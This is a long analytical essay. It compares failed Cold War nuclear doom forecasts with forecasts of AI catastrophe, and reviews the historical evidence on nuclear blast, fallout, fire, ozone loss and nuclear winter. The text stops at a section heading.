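# Proven Nuclear Weapons and Unproven AI Capabilities: What the Difference Means for Arguments from Failed Doom Forecasts

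## The nuclear forecasts, the AI forecasts and the argument that connects them

A doom forecast is a prediction that a technology will probably cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization, usually within a stated period. Scientists, philosophers and campaigners made many such forecasts about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Civilization survived, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In the 2020s, doom forecasts about artificial intelligence reached a wide public. People who doubt them often cite the nuclear forecasts, arguing that clever people expected the end of the world then too.

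Nuclear weapons had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki before the Cold War forecasters wrote, so they feared a demonstrated capability, meaning a power to do harm that people have observed in use or in a test. Forecasts about AI rest partly on hypothesized capabilities, which forecasters infer from theory, trends or analogy and which no system has yet shown. Whether this difference helps or hurts the doubters depends on what the nuclear forecasters predicted.

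### What the nuclear forecasters predicted

Three predictions are easy to confuse: that a nuclear weapon would go off, that states would fight a nuclear war, and that such a war would end humanity or civilization. Someone can be right about the first and wrong about the other two.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made the boldest of the dated forecasts in his essay "The Future of Mankind", which UnHerd dates to 1950. He wrote that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century. Human life, and perhaps all life on the planet, would end; the population would fall catastrophically and the survivors would revert to barbarism; or a single government would unite the world and hold a monopoly of the major weapons of war. None of these happened. Two of the three outcomes would have left people alive to check the forecast, so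 survivors can fairly judge it, and it was wrong. It is an odd doom forecast, though, because Russell gave no probabilities for the three outcomes, and a reader who thought world government likely could have agreed with every word without expecting a catastrophe.

Russell hedged more when he wrote about extinction by itself. In 1955 he, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a public appeal about hydrogen bombs, which were far more powerful than the weapons of 1945. It warned that a war with such bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race" (quoted in Beard and Bronson, 2023, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*). The sentence describes what a war could do, but gives no date or estimate of whether one would come. Six years later, in *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) described the nuclear age as one in which the human race "may soon be dying".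 This is alarming, but it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong.

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official, made a conditional forecast in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960). If the nuclear powers accepted a restriction of nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, they would run a finite risk. If they reached no agreement, the arms race would accelerate and other countries would join it. China and several other states would then have a stock of bombs within six years at most. Snow wrote, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," and called this second course "not a risk but a certainty".

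Snow's certainty was conditional, and the event he called certain was an explosion, through accident, folly or madness. Anyone who cites him as having called nuclear war certain within a decade drops the condition and changes the event. The second course he described did not fully happen either. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests above ground but still allowed underground tests. Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than some leaders feared. Beard and Bronson report that President Kennedy expected perhaps 25 nuclear states by the end of the 1970s, whereas only ten states have ever built the weapons, and one of those, South Africa, has since given them up. A strict reader could still judge Snow's forecast wrong, since the treaty was partial and the arms race went on for decades without the explosions he foresaw.

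Snow's reasoning also didn't support his ten-year deadline. He appealed to the "statistical truth" that if enough states make enough bombs, some of the bombs will blow up. If every bomb has a small yearly chance of going off, and that chance never shrinks towards zero, then an explosion does become nearly certain given enough bombs and enough years. But to predict one within ten years, Snow needed an estimate of the rate, and he didn't give one.

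The Doomsday Clock is probably the most familiar item in this record and the hardest to score. Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight, which stood for nuclear apocalypse. She chose the position for how it looked on the page; the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* quotes her as saying "it suited my eye". The editor moved the hands to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet test. The clock was set to two minutes in 1953, after the first hydrogen bombs, and back to seventeen in 1991. The current setting of 85 seconds, from January 2026, is the closest to midnight so far. The Bulletin's statement explaining it, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), covers climate change, engineered organisms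 and AI as well as nuclear arms.

That statement contains no probability or date. In its answers to common questions, reprinted by Middle East Transparent, the magazine says the Clock "is not a forecasting tool". Eighty-five seconds to midnight therefore doesn't correspond to any probability, and nobody can count the 79 years without a midnight as 79 failed predictions. The Clock's rhetoric can fairly be criticized for giving the public a strong impression of imminence while its keepers commit themselves to nothing, but that doesn't make the Clock a failed prediction.

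Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 study that put the probability of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61 percent, and they add that we may never know what the chances really were. That estimate left a 39 percent chance of no nuclear war, so the fact that none occurred doesn't refute it. The estimate also covers only war, and the probability that a nuclear war would lead to extinction is a separate one.

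### The argument from failed forecasts

Forecasters of AI catastrophe claim that AI systems may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, either because people misuse them or lose control of them. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, a critic of these forecasts, traces the most influential version to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that version, a sufficiently intelligent machine would by default exterminate humanity in pursuit of its own goals, unless researchers align those goals with human ones on the first try. Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates, but *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, came with dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can match people at most mental work). The most likely single year was 2027, and the medians ranged from 2028 to 2032.

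A doubter who uses the nuclear record to judge such claims needs two ideas from statistics. A reference class is the set of past cases to which one compares a new case to estimate its probability. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class. An insurer who knows only a new driver's age can look up how often drivers of that age crash, which is usually a better start than a guess based on a first impression. But every case belongs to many classes. A warning that AI will end civilization belongs to the class of predictions that technology will do so, which has a base rate of zero so far. It also belongs to the class of warnings from people who work on the technology they warn about, and nobody has a clear count of how often those come true.

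With these ideas the argument runs as follows.

1. Since the First World War, serious people have repeatedly forecast that some technology would soon destroy civilization.
2. Every such forecast whose time has run out has failed.
3. Forecasts of AI catastrophe belong to the same reference class.
4. Unless there is strong evidence that a new case differs from its class, one should believe it about as readily as the record of the class warrants.
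5. So forecasts of AI catastrophe deserve very little belief.

Landau-Taylor supports the first two premises with a long list of forecasts. It starts in the 1930s, when the British statesman Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, chiefly through air attack. Next come fears of nuclear blast, worldwide fallout and nuclear winter (a cooling of the climate by soot from burning cities), followed by Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s and predictions that raw materials would run out and the planet would become too hot to live on. For the third premise, he describes a pattern that these forecasts share. Thinkers first show that some extreme version of a danger would end civilization, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Then they or their popularizers move from "possible in principle" to "soon" on much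 looser grounds. He adds that the public always wants such stories but loses interest in each one after about twenty or thirty years.

He does not draw the conclusion in the fifth line, at least not in that form. He writes that each prediction has its own reasoning, "which should be evaluated apart from the broader trend", and he ends by asking readers to judge each one on its technical merits. His history supports a weaker, more defensible claim. If people have an appetite for doom whether or not it is near, then the fact that respected people forecast it is, by itself, weak evidence that it is coming. This is a reason to discount the forecasters' testimony, but it does not affect the strength of their arguments.

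The second premise is weaker than it looks, judging by the nuclear texts. Russell's three-way forecast of 1950 failed outright. Snow's depended on a condition that was only partly met. The sentence in the manifesto is untested because nobody has fought a war with hydrogen bombs, and no event could prove the Clock wrong. Landau-Taylor himself notes that the careful writers speak only of possible scenarios, so events never publicly prove them wrong. He criticizes them for this, with some justice, since a warning that nothing could refute is worth little as a prediction. But such a warning can't also count as a failed prediction. The clearer failures on his list, such as Ehrlich's famines, mostly don't concern nuclear weapons.

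Scott Alexander makes a different objection to the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He criticises people who name one past worry that came to nothing (overpopulation, global cooling, in one case the alarm over coffee) and conclude that the worry about AI will come to nothing too. Other worries came true, he replies, and he asks how anyone knows that AI isn't more like those. He says plenty of prophecies of mass death were right, including those about the Second World War and AIDS. People also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin until the harm was well under way. To use "people worry too much" as a rule, one would have to show that false alarms outnumber ignored or accurate ones, and Alexander thinks that nobody has done this and that perhaps nobody could.

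How the cases are chosen also matters. Someone who looks for failed worries will always find some, so an example found that way should barely change a sensible listener's opinion, though one from an unbiased survey of past worries should change it a little more. Alexander applies the same test to his own side and concludes that one of its favourite stories, about a physicist who wrongly declared something impossible, has much the same defect.

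The objection applies only partly to Landau-Taylor. He offers a list rather than a single anecdote, and if the class is strictly "predictions that technology would end civilization", he hasn't left out any successful predictions, because there are none. But his list also includes Ehrlich's prediction of famine in the 1970s, which would have caused mass death but left most of humanity alive. A class that includes such predictions must also include the warnings of mass death that proved correct, so its base rate is no longer zero. A defender of the argument could keep the base rate at zero by using the strict class, but that would probably shorten the list.

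### Three links

Some of this confusion goes away if one stops treating a doom forecast as a single claim. For doom to occur, three conditions must hold. The power to do the harm must exist (the capability link). Someone must use it, or it must escape control (the use link). And the result must be extinction or collapse, as opposed to something terrible that people recover from (the effect link). The probability of doom over a given period is then the product:

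P(doom) = P(capability) × P(use given capability) × P(extinction given use)

"Extinction" here includes the collapse of civilization. The word "given" marks a conditional probability. The second factor is the chance that somebody uses the power or loses control of it in a world where it exists, and the third is the chance of extinction in a world where that has happened. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so one small factor is enough to make doom unlikely. If doom doesn't happen, at least one of the three steps didn't happen, but survival alone doesn't show which.

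The history often shows which link in a forecast failed. Baldwin's bombers existed by 1940 and air forces used them on cities across Europe, much as he had feared. Landau-Taylor credits the forecasters of that period with predicting this. European civilization survived, however, so the forecast failed at the effect link. The doom branches of Russell's 1950 forecast failed one link earlier, because the weapons existed but no state used them. We therefore don't know whether their use would have ended humanity. A list that records both forecasts only as "failed" omits this difference, which one would want to know before applying the lesson to a new technology.

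The nuclear and AI cases differ in the first link. For the power to destroy a city, a nuclear forecaster could set the first factor at one. Russell dates the start of the nuclear age, "for the general public", to the bombing of Hiroshima, and after that he did not need to persuade anybody that such weapons worked. Only the other two links were in doubt. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has to argue for the first link too, and Landau-Taylor thinks the modern argument is mostly about that link. He says the idea that superhuman machines would be dangerous is old, and that present forecasters add the claim that such machines are coming soon.

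The nuclear forecasts failed even though forecasters could take the capability link as settled, which AI forecasters cannot do. One could argue that this extra doubtful link makes the AI forecasts even less believable. One could equally argue that the nuclear record cannot show how often forecasters get the capability link wrong, because that link was never in question. The proof of capability may also be part of why the nuclear forecasts failed, since every statesman had seen photographs of the two ruined cities. If so, a technology without such proof may lack that protection.

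## What Hiroshima and the nuclear tests proved

The photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left no doubt that atomic bombs worked, but no one could tell from them how large the explosions had been, how many people had died, or what a bomb of another size would do. Investigators spent decades on these questions, and some of their early answers were badly wrong.

### How large the explosions were

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons) of TNT. *Bomb Parameters*, a chapter by Kerr, Young and colleagues in a reassessment of the survivors' radiation doses, gives yields of 16 kilotons for Hiroshima and 21 for Nagasaki, each plus or minus 2.

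The Nagasaki figure is more reliable because the United States exploded the same design in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 and twice more at Bikini Atoll in 1946, and scientists could analyse the debris. The Hiroshima design exploded only once, in the attack itself, and some of the measurements failed. Physicists had planned to film the growing fireball from an accompanying aircraft and to record the air pressure with instruments on parachutes. The pressure record from Hiroshima survived, but a faulty developing machine ruined the film. On the Nagasaki mission, the photographic plane took off without its camera operator, circled the wrong island and missed the explosion.

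Malik (1985), in *The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Nuclear Explosions*, notes that earlier estimates for Hiroshima ranged from 6 to 23 kilotons. He settled on 15, with an error of at most 20 percent, because several independent kinds of evidence gave nearly the same number. Blast and heat damage gave about 15, as did the gamma-ray doses and the radioactivity that neutrons had induced in sulphur. The pressure record gave 16 to 17. His figure and the later estimate of 16 kilotons agree within their margins of error.

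Researchers estimated the height of the Hiroshima explosion from the shadows it left. The flash scarred exposed stone except where something blocked it, so the angle of a shadow showed the direction of the fireball. Kerr and colleagues cite one study that used 1,172 such measurements from 37 sites in the city, mostly graveyards, and found an average burst height of 606 metres.

### What the surveys found

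The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, a government body that had just finished studying the bombing of Germany, carried out the main damage survey. For ten weeks from October 1945, it had more than 110 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, including engineers, architects, doctors and fire experts. Its report, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, states that fire almost completely burned out 4.4 square miles of Hiroshima. By the official Japanese count, the bomb destroyed 62,000 of the 90,000 buildings in the urban area.

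A bomb's yield alone is a poor guide to the damage it does to a city. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima but did less damage. Nearly complete devastation covered about 1.8 square miles of Nagasaki, and 27 percent of its homes were completely destroyed. Hills confined the worst of the blast to one valley, and no firestorm developed. In Hiroshima, hundreds of fires on flat ground merged and drew in winds of 30 to 40 miles an hour.

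Blast pressure alone rarely killed people. Japanese doctors who examined 106 victims in Hiroshima a few days after the attack found ruptured eardrums in only three. Burns and collapsing buildings caused most of the deaths, and the Survey attributed 15 to 20 percent of the deaths to radiation.

Nobody knows how many people died. The Survey's investigators estimated 70,000 to 80,000 dead in Hiroshima and over 35,000 in Nagasaki. For Hiroshima, the British Mission to Japan estimated 70,000 to 90,000, and the occupation authorities later published figures of 78,150 dead and 13,983 missing. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, which studies the survivors' health, now gives much higher ranges. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* puts deaths within two to four months at 90,000 to 166,000 in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki.

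The estimates differ partly because so little evidence survived. The bombs destroyed the military's personnel records. Entire families died, leaving nobody to report them, relief workers cremated bodies in large numbers, and both cities held forced labourers whom nobody had counted. But much of the gap for Hiroshima comes from disagreement about how many people were in the city that morning. The Survey assumed about 245,000 and estimated that the bomb killed 30 percent of them. RERF assumes 340,000 to 350,000. Applying the Survey's 30 percent to RERF's population gives a little over 100,000 dead, which is within RERF's range. Reaching the top of that range also requires a higher death rate, of nearly half the people in the city.

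The dispute hardly matters for the capability link, since even by the lowest of these counts, a single bomb killed about 70,000 people. According to the Survey, the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had already killed about as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did, and it destroyed nearly 16 square miles. But that raid took hundreds of bombers, while Hiroshima took one aircraft carrying one bomb. The summary report, *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey*, says of atomic energy that "the overwhelming scale of its possibilities had been demonstrated".

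### From 15 kilotons to a megaton

No state has dropped a nuclear weapon on a city larger than the bombs used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so what we know about the effects of a megaton explosion on a city comes from calculation.

An explosion pushes a wave of compressed air outwards. The quantity to follow is the overpressure, the amount by which the pressure in the wave exceeds normal air pressure. The energy of the wave spreads through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. Eight times the energy can therefore bring twice the radius to the same overpressure, and a thousand times the energy can do it for ten times the radius. Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan give the rule in their handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977) as

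d = d₁ × W^(1/3)

where W is the yield in kilotons, d₁ is the distance at which a one-kiloton burst produces a given overpressure, and d is the distance at which the larger burst produces the same one. The height of the burst has to grow by the same factor, or one is comparing two different kinds of explosion.

Going from 15 kilotons to 1 megaton multiplies the yield by about 67. The cube root of 67 is about 4.1, so each overpressure reaches about four times as far. Area grows with the square of the radius, and therefore with the two-thirds power of the yield, so it increases about 16 times. At Hiroshima, an overpressure of 5 pounds per square inch, which is enough to knock down most houses, reached about 1.6 kilometres from ground zero, the point directly under the explosion. For a one-megaton explosion at a height scaled up in the same proportion, to about 2.4 kilometres, that distance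 is about 6.4 kilometres. The area inside the circle grows from about 8 square kilometres to nearly 130.

The rule also implies that big bombs waste energy. The megaton weapon releases 67 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb but flattens only 16 times the area, so 67 well-spaced Hiroshima bombs would flatten about four times as much ground as the megaton weapon. The same rule explains why the Hiroshima yield was so hard to estimate from the ruins. Yield is proportional to the cube of the damage distance, so a 10 percent error in the distance becomes an error of about a third in the yield.

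Physicists could check the cube-root rule against tests over a very wide range of yields. A blog post on weapons effects, *Physical understanding of the blast wave and cratering* (2006), reproduces a chart, credited to a 1959 test report, that uses the rule to put surface bursts from 1 kiloton to 14.8 megatons on one scale. Glasstone and Dolan still relied on the rule more than twenty years after the first multi-megaton tests, which they would be unlikely to have done if it had failed at high yields.

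Blast prediction works best in still, uniform air over smooth ground. *Capabilities of nuclear weapons* (1978), a military handbook from the Defense Nuclear Agency, warns that blast waves are less predictable near the ground than in free air because the earth reflects them imperfectly. It also allows a wider margin of error below half a pound per square inch, mainly because the atmosphere alters the wave at long range. These corrections are modest at the pressures that flatten houses. Hills can matter more, as they did in Nagasaki.

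### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Nuclear testing was then in its ninth year. Physicists expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded about 15 (Torres, 2023, *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*).

The designers' mistake was about the lithium in the fuel. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Tritium decays too quickly to store conveniently, so the Bravo bomb made its own from lithium during the explosion. Natural lithium has two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the atom splits and yields tritium. The designers counted on this reaction and treated the lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb, as nearly inert. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7,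 into tritium, helium and another neutron. The extra tritium fed more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium.

The designers had left one reaction out of an otherwise sound calculation, and they had seen no sign of the error in earlier tests. Such errors could also make a bomb weaker than planned. Five weeks later, another bomb in the same series, Koon, produced about 110 kilotons when its designers had expected roughly a megaton.

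Blast distances grow with the cube root of yield, so a yield 2.5 times the predicted one extends them by only about 36 percent. The fallout was much worse. The explosion threw up some ten million tons of pulverized coral coated with radioactive material, which came down over roughly 7,000 square miles of ocean and islands. It fell on the people of Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utirik atolls, whom the US Navy did not finish evacuating until three days after the test. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. By evening the crew had signs of radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, later died.

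Hiroshima and Nagasaki had given little warning of this. Both bombs burst high in the air, at about 600 and 500 metres. The 1979 report *The Effects of Nuclear War* explains that a fireball that doesn't reach the ground digs no crater and produces negligible immediate fallout. Most of the radiation injuries in the two cities came from gamma rays and neutrons in the explosion itself. These travel at most several kilometres through air at sea level, according to *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*. RERF's highest estimate of the fallout dose anywhere in the two cities is 0.24 gray, while a fatal dose is usually several gray.

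The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suggested that radiation was dangerous only near the explosion. American civil defence officials believed this until the 1954 tests showed that wind could carry deadly fallout nearly 200 miles. Torres quotes a 1955 leaflet in which they admitted that, before those tests, people a few miles from a target could assume they were safe.

A more accurate yield prediction would have helped, but a 6-megaton surface burst would probably still have spread dangerous fallout far downwind. Where the fallout lands depends on the soil the fireball sucks up, the height of the cloud, and the wind at every level the particles fall through, none of which the cube-root rule accounts for.

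### Why war planners left out fire

For most of the Cold War, US planners counted the damage their weapons would do to a target by blast and left out the damage from fire. This omission is stranger, because the evidence had been available since August 1945, when fire burned out the centre of Hiroshima. The Survey traced one of the fires that the bomb started to a spot 13,700 feet from ground zero, more than two and a half times the distance at which the blast pressure fell to 5 pounds per square inch.

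In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden tried to explain why nuclear planners left fire out of their damage estimates. The planners' own reason was that nobody could predict fire. Rain, wind, humidity, and the spacing and materials of the buildings all affect whether a fire takes hold, and Nagasaki had no firestorm even though its bomb was larger than Hiroshima's. If planners must guarantee that a target will be destroyed, it is sensible for them not to count damage that might not happen.

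Eden thinks this reason came largely from the planners' own history. American air officers had entered the Second World War committed to hitting particular factories and installations with high explosive, and their analysts learned to measure structural damage from blast. After the war the same community wrote the manuals, rated targets by their resistance to blast, and paid for blast research. Fire research got less money and attention, so fire stayed hard to predict, which seemed to justify leaving it out. In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a method for predicting fire damage. US officials considered adopting it around 1990 but dropped the effort.

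Brode's group argued that fire becomes more predictable as bombs get larger, because a large weapon would start fires over such a wide area at once that they would merge and make their own winds, which would overwhelm the local weather. The reach of fire also grows faster with yield than the reach of blast. Heat from the fireball spreads over the surface of a growing sphere, so in perfectly clear air the distance at which it can ignite a given material grows with the square root of the yield. Going from 15 kilotons to a megaton would multiply that distance by about 8, against about 4 for blast. Real air absorbs and scatters some of the heat, so the true factor for fire is lower, but it is still higher than the factor for blast. One therefore can't estimate the area a megaton bomb would burn by multiplying Hiroshima's 4.4 burned square miles by 16, which is roughly how much the blast area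 would grow.

Eden makes a good case that habit and funding kept the planners from learning more about fire. The claim that they could have predicted fire damage as reliably as blast damage is less convincing. The blast rule rests on instrument readings from many tests, whereas no one has measured how a city burns after a large nuclear explosion. Hiroshima's houses were wooden and stood in large clusters without masonry walls between them, and a city of concrete towers might burn quite differently. Still, leaving fire out of a damage estimate assumes that it does no damage, which is almost certainly wrong. Planners can defend that assumption as cautious, but it makes estimates of how many people a war would kill too low.

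### The proof and the calculation

By the mid-1950s, it was beyond dispute that one nuclear weapon could destroy a city, as had happened twice, and that engineers could build far more powerful ones. The Bravo test had released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba, came later and was about 3,300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

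Nobody has observed what a one-megaton bomb does to a city, so this is a calculated effect, which physicists work out from a tested model. The blast calculation is good enough that few people would doubt it. It also shows that "one bomb, one city" does not hold for every city. Hiroshima was small, flat and built of wood, whereas Greater London covers about 1,570 square kilometres. A one-megaton bomb would produce a blast pressure of at least 5 pounds per square inch over about 8 percent of that area, and a Bravo-sized bomb would do so over about half.

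Estimates of fallout and fire were much poorer, and both were too low. Civil defence officials told people a few miles from a target that they were safe, and planners counted buildings as standing that would probably have burned. The destruction of two cities had not prevented either mistake. It had encouraged the one about fallout, because both bombs burst high in the air and so produced little local fallout. After the Bravo test, Russell and others began to say that a war with such bombs might kill everyone. No test could check this claim, because it concerned the effects of thousands of explosions on the whole planet.

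## From destroyed cities to human extinction: the part of the nuclear forecast that was never demonstrated

Counting bombs can't show that a nuclear war would kill everyone. The world's stockpile peaked in the 1980s at over 70,000 warheads, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review. By the cube-root rule, a one-megaton bomb knocks down most houses over about 130 square kilometres, or perhaps 150 if it bursts at the best height for doing so. If every warhead had a yield of one megaton, which is far more than most had, and no blast areas overlapped, heavy blast damage would cover between 9 and 10.5 million square kilometres, or 6 to 7 percent of the world's about 149 million square kilometres of land.

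That percentage understates how many people such an attack could kill. Cities cover only a few percent of the world's land, so this many megaton bombs could in principle have flattened nearly all of them. But in the 1980s more than half of humanity lived in the countryside, and real war plans assigned many warheads to missile silos and airfields, often more than one to a target. To kill the people outside the blast areas, a war would have to have global effects. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and rejected the idea. Later forecasters proposed worldwide fallout, the loss of the ozone layer and nuclear winter.

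### Worldwide fallout and the cobalt bomb

In August 1945 Bertrand Russell wrote in an article that mankind must either perish or acquire some common sense. But the worst outcome he described was the destruction of all large cities, after which the survivors would live in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages. Torres, who quotes the article, finds almost no mention of human extinction before 1954. However, the end of human life was one of three outcomes Russell forecast in 1950, and in the same year the physicist Leo Szilard described a bomb that might cause it. The idea was still unusual then, but it became common after the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which left traces of fallout in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and parts of Europe.

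On 23 December 1954, Bertrand Russell told six or seven million radio listeners that the best authorities unanimously agreed that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely" to put an end to the human race. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of July 1955 repeated the claim in almost the same words, but changed "quite likely" to "might possibly". Russell may have softened the wording because the scientists whose signatures he wanted would not go further. Neither text included a calculation. By 1959 the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan had proposed the word "omnicide" for the new crime of killing all of humanity.

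For fallout to kill everyone, a lethal dose would have to reach every inhabited place, and radioactive decay works against this. Glasstone and Dolan's handbook gives a rule of thumb for the dose rate R from fresh fission products, t hours after an explosion:

R = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

where R₁ is the rate after one hour. Since 7^1.2 is about 10, the rate falls tenfold each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. After two days it is down to about a hundredth, and after two weeks to about a thousandth. Bravo's coarse coral dust was so dangerous because much of it came down within hours. Dust fine enough to travel round the world stays up for weeks or longer, and by the time it lands it has lost most of its strength and spread over an enormous area. The long-lived remainder, chiefly strontium-90 and caesium-137, can cause cancers for decades but doesn't kill people quickly.

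Szilard's proposed cobalt bomb would produce fallout that stayed dangerous for longer. If a designer surrounds a hydrogen bomb with ordinary cobalt, neutrons from the explosion turn some of it into cobalt-60, which has a half-life of about 5.3 years. The dust could therefore drift around the world and still be dangerous when it landed. But because cobalt-60 decays slowly, it also gives off its radiation slowly, so an attacker would need to spread a great deal of it over the whole planet. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that nobody built such a bomb and that weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. He calls this effectively impossible, which may be too strong, since an attacker could use more cobalt to make up for uneven spreading. But Szilard meant the bomb as a warning about what was becoming possible, and no known arsenal has ever contained one.

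A recent University of Exeter study simulated how ordinary fallout would spread from a war on the border between Russia and Ukraine with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each. About 40 percent of the long-lived radioactive material came down in the southern hemisphere, according to Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*. However, Rambler's *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины* gives the highest accumulated dose in distant countries as 0.9 millisieverts, less than people get from natural sources in a year. The simulated war released only a tenth of Bravo's energy, so we can infer little from it about a large war.

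The notice for CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), which the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon is due to give at Stanford in October, includes a rough estimate of deaths in a large nuclear war. It says explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, ten times as many as fallout. Tens of millions of deaths from radiation would be an unprecedented disaster, but far short of the universal death that Russell feared.

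### The ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A nuclear fireball makes air so hot that its nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide, and a large bomb carries this gas into the stratosphere. There, nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes nitrogen dioxide. The nitrogen dioxide then loses the extra atom to a free oxygen atom and turns back into nitric oxide, which can destroy more ozone.

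In 1975 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a war of 10,000 megatons would destroy between 30 and 70 percent of the northern hemisphere's ozone, though it expected the human species to survive. The concern then faded somewhat as the superpowers replaced their largest bombs with smaller ones, whose clouds carry less ozone-destroying nitric oxide into the stratosphere.

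Concern about ozone loss returned because of smoke. Soot in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites simulations in which 150 million tonnes of soot, the usual assumption for a war between the United States and Russia, destroy about 75 percent of the world's ozone at the worst point. For a regional war with 5 million tonnes, it cites estimates of 20 to 40 percent. One of those estimates puts the June ultraviolet index at 12 to 21 over the most populous parts of North America and southern Europe; anything above 11 counts as extreme. Where the smoke rises also matters. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports simulations by Zhihong Zhuo's team in which a small war in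 the tropics did as much damage to ozone as a larger one further north.

Radiation at these levels would burn skin quickly and harm crops and plankton. It is unlikely to kill everyone by itself, because people can cover up or stay indoors at midday. The larger modern estimates also depend on soot reaching the stratosphere, so they are no more certain than nuclear winter.

### The chain behind nuclear winter

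In December 1983 Richard Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the paper known by their initials, TTAPS. Its main case was a 5,000-megaton war in which smoke and dust blocked so much sunlight that continental interiors cooled to between −15 and −25 °C. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and others wrote that they could not exclude human extinction. Their claim was much more careful than Russell's "quite likely" and, unlike his, rested on a published model.

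The argument begins with the amount of soot that stays in the air long enough to matter, which one can write as a product:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne of burned fuel × share of the soot that rises above the rain

The last factor matters because rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere has no rain, so soot there can last for years. Soot can also rise higher after the fire, because the black particles warm in the sun and heat the air around them, which carries them up. The soot then shades the ground, the land cools, rainfall drops and crops fail.

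Nobody has measured these factors for a modern city under nuclear attack. If each of the five could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, their product could be 32 times too high or too low. The errors would probably partly cancel, but the published ranges are still wide. Turco and colleagues estimated in 1990 that a full-scale war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would produce 20 to 290 million tonnes of soot, according to Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*.

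The first climate calculation was crude as well. TTAPS modelled a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or oceans. Oceans store heat and slow the cooling of nearby land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model that included all three. The cooling was much milder, closer to autumn than to winter, and they judged the chance of a global apocalypse to be vanishingly small. They still expected the disruption to farming to threaten people in countries that had not been bombed. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that the large international studies of the period also predicted less extreme freezing than TTAPS, but still a planetary catastrophe.

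From 2007, newer models predicted longer-lasting cooling. Robock and colleagues, in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, simulated a war with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on subtropical cities. The cooling was weaker than in the old superpower scenarios, but it lasted for years because sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere. Mills and colleagues, in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), found that soot in the stratosphere took 8.7 years to fall to about a third of its initial amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. Cheung and colleagues simulated larger injections of soot, using a Canadian model that represents the stratosphere in less detail, and the same decline took about 3.5 years.

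### The dispute over how high the soot goes

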